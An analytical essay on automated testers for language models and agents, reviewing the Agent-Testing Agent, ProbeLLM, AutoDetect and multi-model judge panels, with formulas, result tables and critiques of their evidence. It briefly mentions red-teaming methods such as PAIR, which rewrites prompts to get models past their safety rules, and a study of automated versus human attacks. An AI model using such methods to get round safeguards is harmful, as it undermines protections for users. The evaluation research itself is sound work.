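ATA first uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to scan the target's source code and turn it into a graph. The nodes are conversation states, and the links are the tool calls or conditions that lead from one state to another. The model then looks for fragile parts of the design, such as a state that no path reaches, faulty logic for retrying a failed step, or an unusual case with no fallback.

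ATA also asks the developer about the agent's purpose and priorities, one question at a time. It collects papers, datasets and bug reports about similar systems in several rounds of web search, using what it finds in one round to reword the next round's queries.

OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, then writes a list of likely weaknesses. Each entry describes the conditions expected to trigger the weakness, how the agent is expected to fail, and what this would look like in a conversation. The developer can approve or change the list. These entries are guesses made before anyone has seen a failure, whereas users of AdaTest++ often started with a surprising output and then tried to explain it.

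ATA runs a parallel thread for each weakness. In each thread, o3 invents a persona with a goal and a manner, such as vague or impatient, and GPT-4.1 mini writes the persona's messages. A medium test lasts at most eight to ten turns and ends early if the persona's goal is met. A judge then reads the transcript, rates it on several criteria, and combines the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. o3 uses the judge's written comments to help design the next test.

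For example, one suspected weakness of a travel-planning agent was handling requests that no trip could satisfy. ATA's persona made such a request, and the planner passed the test by correctly explaining why it was impossible.

### Harder after a pass, easier after a failure

Every thread starts at difficulty 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. After a test at difficulty $d$ with score $s$, ATA calculates a suggested new difficulty:

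$$q(d,s) = d + 3\left(2\sigma\left(\frac{s-5.5}{2}\right)-1\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and ATA cuts off any result below 1 or above 10. A score above 5.5 raises the difficulty and a score below 5.5 lowers it, by at most 3. The next difficulty is a weighted average of the suggestions from all tests in the thread so far:

$$d_{k+1} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(s_i)\,q(d_i,s_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(s_i)}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-|s-5.5|/3}$$

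If the planner scores 8 on the first test, the suggestion is 5.5 + 1.66, so the second test has a difficulty of about 7.16. If the planner then scores 4, the new suggestion is 7.16 − 1.08, or about 6.09. This suggestion gets more weight than the first (0.61 against 0.43) because 4 is closer to 5.5 than 8 is, so the third test has a difficulty of about 6.54. ATA normally stops after three tests.

Komoravolu and Mrini give middling scores more weight because a conversation that goes very well or very badly reveals little about the agent's limit. Standardised exams that adapt to the test-taker use the same idea. In the simplest model, which *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) summarises, a person has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty matches their ability, and answers to such questions are the most informative. The information is proportional to p(1 − p),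 where p is the chance of a correct answer. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%.

Exam designers, however, usually estimate a question's difficulty from many people's answers. ATA instead puts a difficulty number in o3's instructions, along with examples of easy, medium and hard tests. Komoravolu and Mrini don't report checking whether tests at difficulty 7 are harder than tests at difficulty 5.

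How hard a task is for an agent may also depend on whether the user is simulated or real. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted online-shopping tasks by how often GPT-4o completed them when another copy of GPT-4o played the customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Five runs per task is not many, but the second group was not much easier than the first with real people.

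It is also unknown whether adapting the difficulty helps ATA find more failures, since the study has no version with fixed difficulty. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive with random choices in another tester for conversational agents. This tester chooses which change to make to a test, such as leaving out a detail the agent needs. It needed about 52 attempts to write 50 usable tests when it chose adaptively, and between 70 and 75 when it chose at random. But the adaptive tests exposed no more failures than the random ones, and both found fewer than one per run on average.

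### The annotators and ATA had different jobs

Komoravolu and Mrini compared ATA with ten professional annotators on two agents, the travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. For each agent, each annotator invented three personas, held a conversation as each one, rated the agent, and wrote notes, for a total of 30 human conversations per agent. ATA used the same persona format and rating criteria, with three personas per weakness.

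The annotators and ATA had different tasks, although the researchers describe the settings as exactly the same. The annotators were asked to plan a trip to New York City and to request an article about the history of the English language. They varied things like budget, diet and how strict to be about citations, and tried to achieve their persona's goal. ATA was asked to make the agent fail, and it had the source code, the developer's answers and published research to help it. Only ATA tried nonsensical input and illegal requests, as one would expect from these differences.

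The researchers grouped the annotators' notes into categories and counted how many annotators had raised each one. For ATA, they give each category a score, and a higher score means that the agent did better. The last column is for a version of ATA without code analysis or web search.

| Travel planner | Annotators who raised it | ATA's score | Reduced ATA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering context and staying consistent | 7 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
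| Tone | 5 | – | – |
| Handling constraints | 5 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Structure and formatting | 2 | – | – |
| Speed and performance | 1 | 6.9 | – |
| Ambiguous references | – | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Contradictory or impossible constraints | – | 8.9 | – |
| Malformed or nonsensical input | – | 8.7 | – |
| Unsafe or illegal requests | – | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Changes of topic | – | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Invented availability and prices | – | – | 5.0 |

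| Wikipedia writer | Annotators who raised it | ATA's score | Reduced ATA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and sources | 8 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Structure and formatting | 6 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Remembering context and staying consistent | 4 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Factual accuracy | 3 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Tone | 3 | – | – |
| Speed and performance | 2 | 2.3 | – |
| Adapting to the persona | 1 | 6.0 | – |
| Contradictory constraints | – | 3.5 | 5.7 |
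| Safety and harmful content | – | 7.4 | – |
| Overconfidence | – | 5.6 | – |
| Drifting off topic | – | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Nonsensical topics | – | – | 7.4 |

It's not fully clear what these scores measure. The tables label them average ratings, but the method section defines a weakness's overall score as the difficulty the formula would set for the next test. Under that reading, three scores of 8 in a row would give about 8.6, and three scores of 1 would give 1.7, the same as the reduced version's figure for citations. Under either reading, a higher score means the agent did better on the tests.

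### Most of the extra categories are passed tests

ATA covered 18 categories across the two agents, and the annotators raised 12. The difference doesn't establish that ATA found "more diverse" failures, because ATA's count includes every category it tested, whether or not the agent failed, while the annotators' count includes only categories that someone complained about. An annotator who tried an impossible request and got a sensible answer would have had nothing to report.

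Four of the five travel-planner categories that only ATA tested scored above 8 out of 10, so the planner mostly passed these tests. These passes give a developer some useful evidence that the planner copes with nonsense and sudden changes of topic, but they aren't failures that the annotators missed.

A score of 5.5 is a natural threshold for failure, because ATA's formula makes the next test easier when the score is below it. By that standard, the travel planner failed in none of its eight categories. The Wikipedia writer failed in three of its ten: speed (2.3), contradictory constraints (3.5) and context (4.3). Annotators had also raised speed and context, so contradictory constraints was the only clear failure that ATA alone found.

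Two other categories that only ATA tested scored close to the threshold: unsafe requests for the planner (5.8) and overconfidence for the writer (5.6). A category could get a middling score even if one of its three conversations went badly, and for an illegal request even one is worth knowing about. The paper doesn't list the individual failures, so it's impossible to count them.

The low score of 2.3 for speed is also hard to interpret, because the judge rates a transcript and its criteria for the Wikipedia writer were citations, completeness, style and overall usefulness. The score may partly reflect bad articles rather than slow writing.

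"More severe" does not fare much better. These are the average ratings out of 5:

| Agent | Criterion | Annotators | ATA | Reduced ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | Constraint handling | 4.07 | 3.53 | 3.17 |
| Travel planner | Communication | 3.63 | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Travel planner | Overall usefulness | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.44 |
| Wikipedia writer | Citations | 3.53 | 3.60 | 2.24 |
| Wikipedia writer | Completeness | 3.70 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
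| Wikipedia writer | Style and organisation | 3.80 | 4.10 | 3.38 |
| Wikipedia writer | Overall usefulness | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

If ATA had found worse failures, its ratings should be lower. They are lower on two of the seven criteria, both for the travel planner, and higher on the other five. (The paper's abstract says both that ATA's failures are more severe and that it matches the annotators on severity. The ratings fit the second statement better.)

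Even the two lower ratings have more than one possible explanation, because ATA's judge and the annotators rated different conversations. ATA may have set harder tests, or its judge may have been stricter about the same behaviour. Having the judge and the annotators each rate a sample of the other's conversations would have distinguished these explanations.

### Who checks the failures

The model that wrote the tests also judged them, although the cost appendix lists GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so the exact arrangement is uncertain. Komoravolu and Mrini describe using the same model for both as crucial, because the judge needs to know what a test was for, and they point out that the annotators also rated their own conversations. In the conference version, they concede that using the same model is circular and may favour the kinds of failure that language models notice over those that matter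 to people.

There is some sign of this in the results. Seven of the ten annotators complained that the travel planner lost track of context, but ATA gave it 7.2 for keeping track of context. Six complained about the Wikipedia writer's structure and formatting, which ATA scored at 7.6. In both cases ATA tested for the weakness the annotators complained about and mostly reported success. However, no second person checked the complaints, so one can't assume that the annotators were right and the judge was wrong. Some of the formatting complaints may also be minor.

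Lin and colleagues' study illustrates a stricter count. The tester wrote 1,176 tests for a customer-service agent. A separate model read the agent's actual policy, which the tester could not see, and checked whether each test expected the right behaviour. It accepted between 74.3% and 88.3% of the tests, depending on the type of business. The judge reported failures on 15 of the accepted tests, and a human expert confirmed 12.

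The expert also reviewed results from a reimplementation of an older tester, AgentEval. The checking model had upheld 13 of AgentEval's apparent failures, but the expert confirmed only 6. The expert was one of the researchers and knew which tester had produced each result. Neither the checking model nor the expert checked ATA's failures. The developer approves ATA's list of weaknesses, but nobody has to approve the individual tests or verdicts.

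Lin and colleagues also planted faults by rewriting one passage of the agent's policy at a time, then reran the relevant saved tests. The tests detected all eight faults in an airline agent but only four of eight in a retail agent. Komoravolu and Mrini argue that ATA's conversations could also be rerun to test later versions of an agent, but they did not try this or repair either agent.

### Nobody told ATA to look at tone

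Five annotators raised concerns about the travel planner's tone, and three about the Wikipedia writer's. ATA reported nothing about tone for either agent because tone was not on its list of weaknesses, so no thread tested it. Source code probably reveals little about whether an agent will sound cold or patronising. A developer who cares about tone could quickly add it to the list.

Adding it might not be enough, though. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were generally wordier and more polite than people, and less likely to push back when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent completed 63.6%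 of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. Tests with simulated customers may therefore fail to show that an agent becomes curt or defensive when customers are angry.

ATA's personas could be impatient on purpose, so this problem may be smaller for ATA. But Zhou and colleagues found a similar bias in judging. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range and slightly underestimated the agent's task completion. ATA's ratings of the travel planner show the same pattern, at 0.48 higher than the annotators' for communication and 0.42 lower for overall usefulness.

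In this comparison, people were most useful for judging how the conversation felt, which neither the code nor the rating criteria fully captured. Komoravolu and Mrini similarly recommend using ATA first, then having people assess tone and style.

### Without the code and the literature

The reduced version of ATA worked only from the developer's answers. It covered 13 categories instead of 18, and its categories were somewhat more generic. The researchers conclude that code analysis and web search gave the full version broader coverage and more accurate scores.

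The evidence for broader coverage is decent, although it seems to come from one set of results per version. The reduced version also found that the travel planner might invent prices and availability, which the full version missed. The planner scored 5.0 on this problem, lower than any score the full version reported for it, and a made-up hotel price is more serious for a traveller than clumsy handling of nonsense. Another run of the full version might have listed the problem too. The reduced version removed both sources of information at once, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered.

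The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. On categories that people had also raised, the variance of the reduced version's scores was 7.15, compared with 3.23 for the full version. Komoravolu and Mrini take the higher variance as a sign of poor calibration, but an agent that is good at some things and bad at others should get widely spread scores. Repeated runs on the same category would have been a better test.

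The full version's ratings differ from the annotators' by 0.33 points on average, and the reduced version's by 0.51. Yet the reduced version is closer on four of the seven criteria. Its larger average difference comes mostly from citations, which it rated 2.24 and the annotators rated 3.53. Reading about how such agents fabricate sources may help a tester write fairer tests of them, but this evidence covers only one criterion for one agent.

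### Half an hour against ten days

A full run of ATA took 20 to 30 minutes on a laptop, while the annotators' round took ten days. The conversations and judging took up about half of ATA's run time, and web search and writing the report took up most of the rest.

Those ten days include scheduling. Each annotator worked for eight hours, four on each agent, so ten people working at the same time could have finished one agent in four hours. Testing each agent took ATA half an hour of computing and took the annotators 40 hours of work in total. A developer can therefore run ATA after every significant change to an agent, but will hire ten annotators only occasionally.

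At $20 an hour, the annotators cost an estimated $1,600 for both agents, or $800 per agent, not counting coordination. Komoravolu and Mrini estimate that a run of ATA costs about $3 for six weaknesses and 18 conversations, but this doesn't match the token counts and prices in their appendix. Those imply more than $60 if the prices are per thousand tokens, as printed, and less than a dollar if they are per million, the usual unit. ATA is much cheaper than the annotators at any of these prices, as GPT-3.5 was in the Delft study. The ATA figures exclude the developer's time for answering questions and reading the report.

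ATA's other advantage is that it runs three tests on the same weakness, while each annotator followed their own interests. This should make it easier to tell a failure region from a single odd answer, and it gives the developer three related transcripts to examine. But the study doesn't measure that benefit, and three conversations are still few.

### Ten people are not one tester

ATA tested more of the categories raised by the ten annotators than the average annotator did, but it missed some that they found as a group. The annotators raised 20 points about the travel planner, an average of two of the five categories per person, and ATA tested three of the five. For the Wikipedia writer, the annotators averaged 2.7 of seven categories, and ATA tested six.

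Groups have a large built-in advantage in this kind of count. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, studied how many faults in a design come to light as the number of testers grows. If each tester finds a share $L$ of the problems, then $n$ testers together find

$$1-(1-L)^n$$

*Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) reports that $L$, the share of problems a single tester finds, was typically 31% across many projects. At that rate, three testers together find about 67% of the problems, five find 84%, and ten find 98%. An automated tester that found 60% in one run would find nearly twice as many problems as a typical person, but fewer than three typical people together.

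The same problem affects security testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports on 29 scenarios in which people as a group succeeded in all 29 and an automated search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried every scenario, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Whether people did better than the search therefore depends on whether they are counted as a group or individually.

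Giving the ten people and the program equal resources would help, but it isn't obvious whether to equalize attempts, hours or money, and the choice affects which side has the advantage. People also spread their effort unevenly. They give up on a scenario that bores them and work all afternoon on one that interests them, whereas a program usually uses as much as its settings allow.

Ten runs of ATA would be a fairer match for ten annotators, and a developer could afford them. But the formula applies only if every tester has some chance of finding each problem, independently of the others. Ten people differ in habits, expectations and even dialect, and the agent in Seshadri and colleagues' study completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American English. Ten runs of the same models with the same instructions are much more alike. The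 full and reduced versions of ATA each tested both agents, and none of the four tests produced a category for tone.

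## ProbeLLM: a tree search for groups of related failures

The Agent-Testing Agent tested only the weaknesses it had listed in advance. ProbeLLM, a program that Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead decides after each question whether to ask something similar or move to a new topic, based on where the target model has failed so far. At the end, it groups the failures and describes what those in each group have in common.

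ProbeLLM finds many failures at low cost, but between a third and a half of them belong to no group, and some probably come from mistakes in its reference answers.

### One step of the search

ProbeLLM starts with questions from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that the target model got wrong. From these it grows two trees of new questions, one by broad search and one by local search. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the questions. One step goes like this:

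1. ProbeLLM chooses one of the two trees and then an existing question in it.
2. GPT-5.2 writes a new question based on that one. In local search, it makes a small change, such as a different name or quantity. In broad search, it sees a sample of the topics covered so far and has to pick a different one.
3. GPT-5.2 works out a reference answer. It can run Python code to do a calculation or search the web for a fact.
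4. The target model answers, and a judge (GPT-5.2 again) compares its answer with the reference.
5. ProbeLLM adds the result to the counts for every question on the path that led to the new one.

In an example from the *Core Concepts* page of ProbeLLM's documentation, a model gives London as the capital of France. Local search would rephrase the question or make it multiple-choice to see whether the model repeats the mistake. If the model had failed on mechanics, heat and optics, broad search might try quantum entanglement or astrophysics.

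Every question needs a definite right answer, so ProbeLLM would not have noticed the travel planner's tone either.

### Why the search may leave a productive branch

ProbeLLM moves down a tree by giving each branch a score and following the highest. For a branch $v$ that grew from a parent question $u$, the score is

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the search has visited a question or branch, $E(v)$ is the number of failures found in the branch, and $\beta$ is the weight on exploration. Lakkaraju and colleagues used nearly the same score to choose among fixed groups of photos. ProbeLLM's branches keep growing, because every step adds a question.

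Suppose the search has visited the parent 20 times and $\beta$ is 0.5. One branch has produced 6 failures in 10 tests and scores 0.60 + 0.27, or about 0.87. Another has produced 1 failure in 2 tests and scores 0.50 + 0.61, or about 1.11. The search takes the second branch, even though its observed failure rate is lower, because two tests are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

A language model could choose the next branch itself, but some evidence suggests that models do this badly. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes search tasks with a limited number of tries. In one task, a model stopped exploring after fewer than ten tries and ended with a poor result. In another, it stayed on the branch it had picked at the start.

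*Re-Search* (2026) found that some models searched too narrowly and another too broadly. In its game, models ask yes-or-no questions to work out the approach behind a research paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 opened only about five main lines of questioning per game. For example, after DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned that a paper used some statistic of a model's weights, it asked dozens of questions to guess which one. GPT-OSS-120B opened 13.7 lines per game and changed direction more often after a "yes" than after a "no".

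These results make a fixed rule look sensible, but Huang and colleagues didn't run ProbeLLM without one, so how much the rule helps is unknown. They found no relationship between the share of broad search, which ranged from 27% to 82%, and the number of failures found. They take this as support for letting the search adapt, but the result would be the same if the split between broad and local search made little difference.

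The rule also counts every failure equally, including false ones. If GPT-5.2 gets a reference answer wrong and then writes variants of the question, it may repeat the mistake in each. The branch will then look productive, so the search will use more of its budget there.

### Grouping failures by what went wrong

To group failures by error rather than by topic, ProbeLLM uses GPT-5.2 to describe how each wrong answer differs from the reference. It then converts the question and this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar failures. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures.

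A language model then describes each group's failure mode. It reads a few failures from the centre of the group and a few from the edge, and each edge case is paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. These successes help show where the failure stops. Some users of AdaTest++ had no successes to compare with because they had saved only the failures.

One group contained database-design tasks. In one of them, the target model had to plan the tables for a public library so that nobody would ever need to correct the same fact in two places. It created a table for authors but also kept the author's name in the table of books. According to the group's description, the model repeats data in this way and writes rules that most database software can't enforce, in both cases because it copies familiar templates without checking them.

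The errors are visible in the answers, but their cause is a guess. A good test would be to write new tasks from the description and see whether the target fails them, but Huang and colleagues didn't do this. They showed five annotators four failures from one group and one from another. The annotators picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the failures in a group are similar, but not that they share a cause, because a chemistry question is easy to spot among four database tasks. The annotators also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness.

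### 500 questions for each of 12 models

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, starting from five benchmarks that cover academic knowledge, language understanding, short Python programs, everyday common sense and popular misconceptions. Each model got 100 new questions per benchmark. Error rates ranged from 31% to 90%.

For four of the models, the researchers compared the groups ProbeLLM found with the groups that came from the models' mistakes on the original benchmarks:

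| Target model | Mean error rate on ProbeLLM's questions | Groups from the benchmarks (average size) | Groups from ProbeLLM (average size) | ProbeLLM cases in no group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 2 (114.0) | 11 (13.6) | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 4 (30.3) | 10 (10.8) | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 4 (60.3) | 19 (12.6) | 37.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 65% | 6 (25.0) | 18 (10.6) | 37.5% |

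When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks and grouped them again, few groups contained failures from both. They conclude that ProbeLLM finds many failure modes that the benchmarks miss.

That may be right, but ProbeLLM's search method could also produce this pattern. Local search writes several variants of the same question, and the variants that the target model fails tend to form a small, tight group. For Llama 3.1 8B, each source supplied about 240 grouped failures, but ProbeLLM's were divided into more groups. Questions written by GPT-5.2 may also differ in style from those in the benchmarks, which would put them in separate groups even where the underlying weakness is the same.

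Across the five models for which the paper gives the figure, HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of the cases outside any group. The paper calls this share the noise rate, and it measures how much of the output the group descriptions leave out. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 11 groups contain about 150 failures, and a developer who reads only the descriptions would miss roughly as many others. The noise rate doesn't measure the share of false failures. An ungrouped failure can be a real one-off mistake, or the only example the search found from a large failure region. A group can also consist entirely of false failures if GPT-5.2 makes the same error in several reference answers.

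Which failures are grouped together also depends on the clustering settings. The researchers tried 25 combinations of settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group in at least one combination shared one, on average, in 55% to 82% of all the combinations, depending on the target model.

Each question cost less than $0.10 on average, including the reference answer and the judging, so testing one model on all five benchmarks cost less than $50. An example for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check.

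### Error rates that depend on who writes the questions

ProbeLLM's error rates can't be used to rank models, because it searches for each model's own weak areas and so asks each one different questions. OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss-20b averaged 37% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59%, but this doesn't show that the small model is better. Each rate depends on how well the search went as well as on the model, and neither is the failure rate that users would see.

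Changing the model that writes the questions changes the results a lot. These are average error rates over four of the benchmarks:

| Target model | Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes | Llama 3.3 70B writes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 do equally well on Claude's questions, but GPT-5.2 is ten points ahead on Llama's. The two writers' questions differ most in programming, where Gemini failed 20% of Claude's and 71% of Llama's. Llama 3.3 70B is the weaker of the two writers, so it is odd that its questions are so much harder. A likely explanation is that more of its reference answers are wrong, but the human checks don't separate the questions by writer.

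A model may also do better on a test it wrote itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write and score translation tests, and each model came first in its own ranking. Writing the test and judging the answers each contributed to the bias, and doing both made it worse.

Large differences between models are probably real despite these problems. Huang and colleagues found that average error rates fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, which is hard to explain by the choice of questions alone. AutoDetect, an earlier system of the same kind, ranked ten models in almost the same order as people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.95. So an adaptive search can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but a gap of a few points is little evidence that one model is better.

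### AutoDetect finds fewer failures and repairs more

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has language models play three roles, called the examiner, the questioner and the assessor. The examiner breaks a task such as high-school mathematics into topics. The questioner writes five questions per topic, sees which ones the target model does worst on, and writes more like those. The assessor reads the failures and suggests new topics, which the examiner adds to its list. GPT-4 supplies the reference answers and scores the target's answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less counts as a failure.

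Cheng and colleagues compared AutoDetect with two methods that mainly exploit what has worked before. OPRO shows a language model its earlier attempts with their scores and asks for a better one. PAIR, which was built to get models to break their safety rules, repeatedly rewrites a prompt. They also compared AutoDetect with Self-Instruct, which writes varied training examples without looking for failures and so provides the untargeted baseline that the Delft study lacked.

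The researchers retrained Llama 2 7B on the data from each method and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions whose fulfilment a program can check:

| Method | Questions the target failed | Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | IFEval score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | – | 32.3% |
| Self-Instruct | 20.4% | 0.40 | 35.7% |
| OPRO | 72.9% | 0.41 | 34.8% |
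| PAIR | 62.3% | 0.45 | 37.2% |
| AutoDetect | 56.8% | 0.25 | 42.5% |

OPRO found the most failures, but training on them improved the model least. Its questions kept returning to the same few weaknesses, and further examples of a weakness add little once a model has learned from several. A developer who chose among the four testers by success rate would have picked the worst one for repairing the model. AutoDetect's data also gave the largest gains in mathematics and programming. Variety can't be the whole explanation, though, because OPRO's programming questions overlapped less than AutoDetect's (0.38 against 0.46).

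ProbeLLM's own comparison with AutoDetect and PAIR is less informative. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, error rates on the five benchmarks were 71% to 90% for ProbeLLM, 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, and 35% to 46% for PAIR. But Huang and colleagues built their own short versions of the other two methods. ProbeLLM took 100 steps per benchmark, while AutoDetect started from five questions per benchmark and ran for at most three rounds, and PAIR rewrote a question at most three times. The researchers acknowledge that the methods have different goals and call the comparison only a reference point.

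### Retraining on 150 to 200 examples

Huang and colleagues also used the failures ProbeLLM found to repair two models. To guard against forgetting, they mixed the failed questions with questions the model had answered correctly. They trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Each model answers every question eight times, the judge gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

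Scores on a set of difficult questions rose until the training set reached about 150 to 200 examples. With more examples, the gains shrank and scores dropped slightly. The researchers suspect that too many similar failures made the models learn narrow patterns, much as AdaTest's first repair made a classifier label every immigration statement neutral. Performance on ordinary benchmark questions stayed steady throughout.

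The difficult questions, however, came from ProbeLLM's own searches. The researchers chose questions with high error rates, most of which the original model had got wrong. They then tested the repaired models on these questions and did not search again. A test set like this can show that a model has improved in the failure regions ProbeLLM had already found, but not whether the repaired model has new weak areas or whether another search would find just as many failures in the old ones. The researchers also don't say whether variants of one question could end up in both the training and the test set.

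Some of the measured gain from training could also be due to chance, unless the researchers scored the original model again on the questions chosen because it had failed them. A model that gets a question right half the time may happen to fail it during the search, and the question then counts as a failure. Without any training, the model would still have an even chance of getting it right on the next attempt.

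Cheng and colleagues have better evidence that such repairs carry over to other questions, because IFEval's questions didn't come from their search. They also repeated the whole loop, with a new search for failures each time. Most of the benefit came from the first round, which raised Llama 2 13B from 34.3% to 43.3%. The next two rounds raised it to 45.4% and then 47.1%.

### How many of the failures are real

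The five annotators, four doctoral students and an undergraduate, also checked ProbeLLM's questions. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and they judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. AutoDetect's annotators checked a sample of 150 questions and judged 98% of them reasonable but only 87.3% of the reference answers correct, a somewhat lower share than ProbeLLM's.

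The reference answers are wrong 6.4% of the time, and these errors distort the results more when the target model is better. When the reference is wrong and the target is right, the judge records a failure. If the target were right every time the reference was wrong, false failures would make up about 8% of those found in Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 80% of its questions, and 22% of those found in GPT-5.2, which failed 29%. The real share for strong models could be higher, because the search ends up in specialised areas, such as a fine detail of magnetic spectroscopy, where GPT-5.2 is itself more likely to make mistakes. The checkers for Adversarial NLI also rejected a larger share of the apparent failures as the target model improved.

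The annotators agreed with ProbeLLM's judge in every case they reviewed, but they checked only whether the judge had correctly compared the target's answer with the reference. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the references were correct.

### 80% agreement and a kappa below zero

One common safeguard is to use several judges. In *AdversaBench*, a small study from June 2026, Khandelwal (2026) had a language model rewrite 45 prompts until Llama 3.1 8B had failed on all of them. Three other models judged each answer, and GPT-4o-mini settled disagreements.

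Each pair of judges agreed between 80% and 87% of the time. That looks reassuring until one asks how often they would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge voted independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

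Suppose two judges each call 90% of the cases failures. By chance, both would say "failure" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "pass" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which is the value Khandelwal found for one pair. The other two pairs had a kappa of about −0.05.

The percentages fit the pilot study's 30 cases better than the final study's 45. If they come from the pilot, the three judges cast seven "pass" votes in total, each on a different case. In each of those seven cases, the other two judges thought the target had done something wrong.

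With so few passes, kappa will be low even for careful judges, so the low value doesn't prove that these judges were guessing. Khandelwal treats it mainly as a sign that failures dominated the data. The cases also seem to be the final attempts, on which the panel had already confirmed a failure. Answers that most judges accepted led to another attempt and were left out of the data. A fairer test would mix in correct answers until about half the cases were passes. Chance agreement would then be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

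The judges split five times on prompts about following instructions, twice on prompts about using tools, and never on reasoning. One disputed prompt asked for a summary in exactly three sentences that also gave a detailed explanation. The target wrote several paragraphs. Two judges called this a failure, one did not, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority. It is hard to say who was right because the two requirements conflict, and a panel can't settle a question that has no right answer. Some of the rewriting rules deliberately add conflicting requirements, so the expected behaviour, which Khandelwal wrote for the original prompt, may no longer fit the new one.

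### Nine judges with two votes

Extra judges help most when they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine models from seven companies. They labelled 1,000 natural language inference examples, each of which 100 people had also labelled, and Kohli took the majority of the people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

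$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 examples and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. People also disagree about many of these examples, which may exaggerate the problem, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only two independent judges on a set of paired answers where the panel was right 92.7% of the time.

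The most direct evidence that models make the same mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best model alone (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

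Errors that models share can mislead an automated tester in two ways. If the model that writes the reference answer and the target model make the same mistake, their answers match and the tester misses a real failure. If several judges share a mistake, they can unanimously mark a correct answer as a failure. ProbeLLM is exposed to both problems because GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, the reference answers and the verdicts.

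Choosing judges from different companies seems the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one would expect. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than those of models from different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why accuracy matters more. If two judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept it is

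$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

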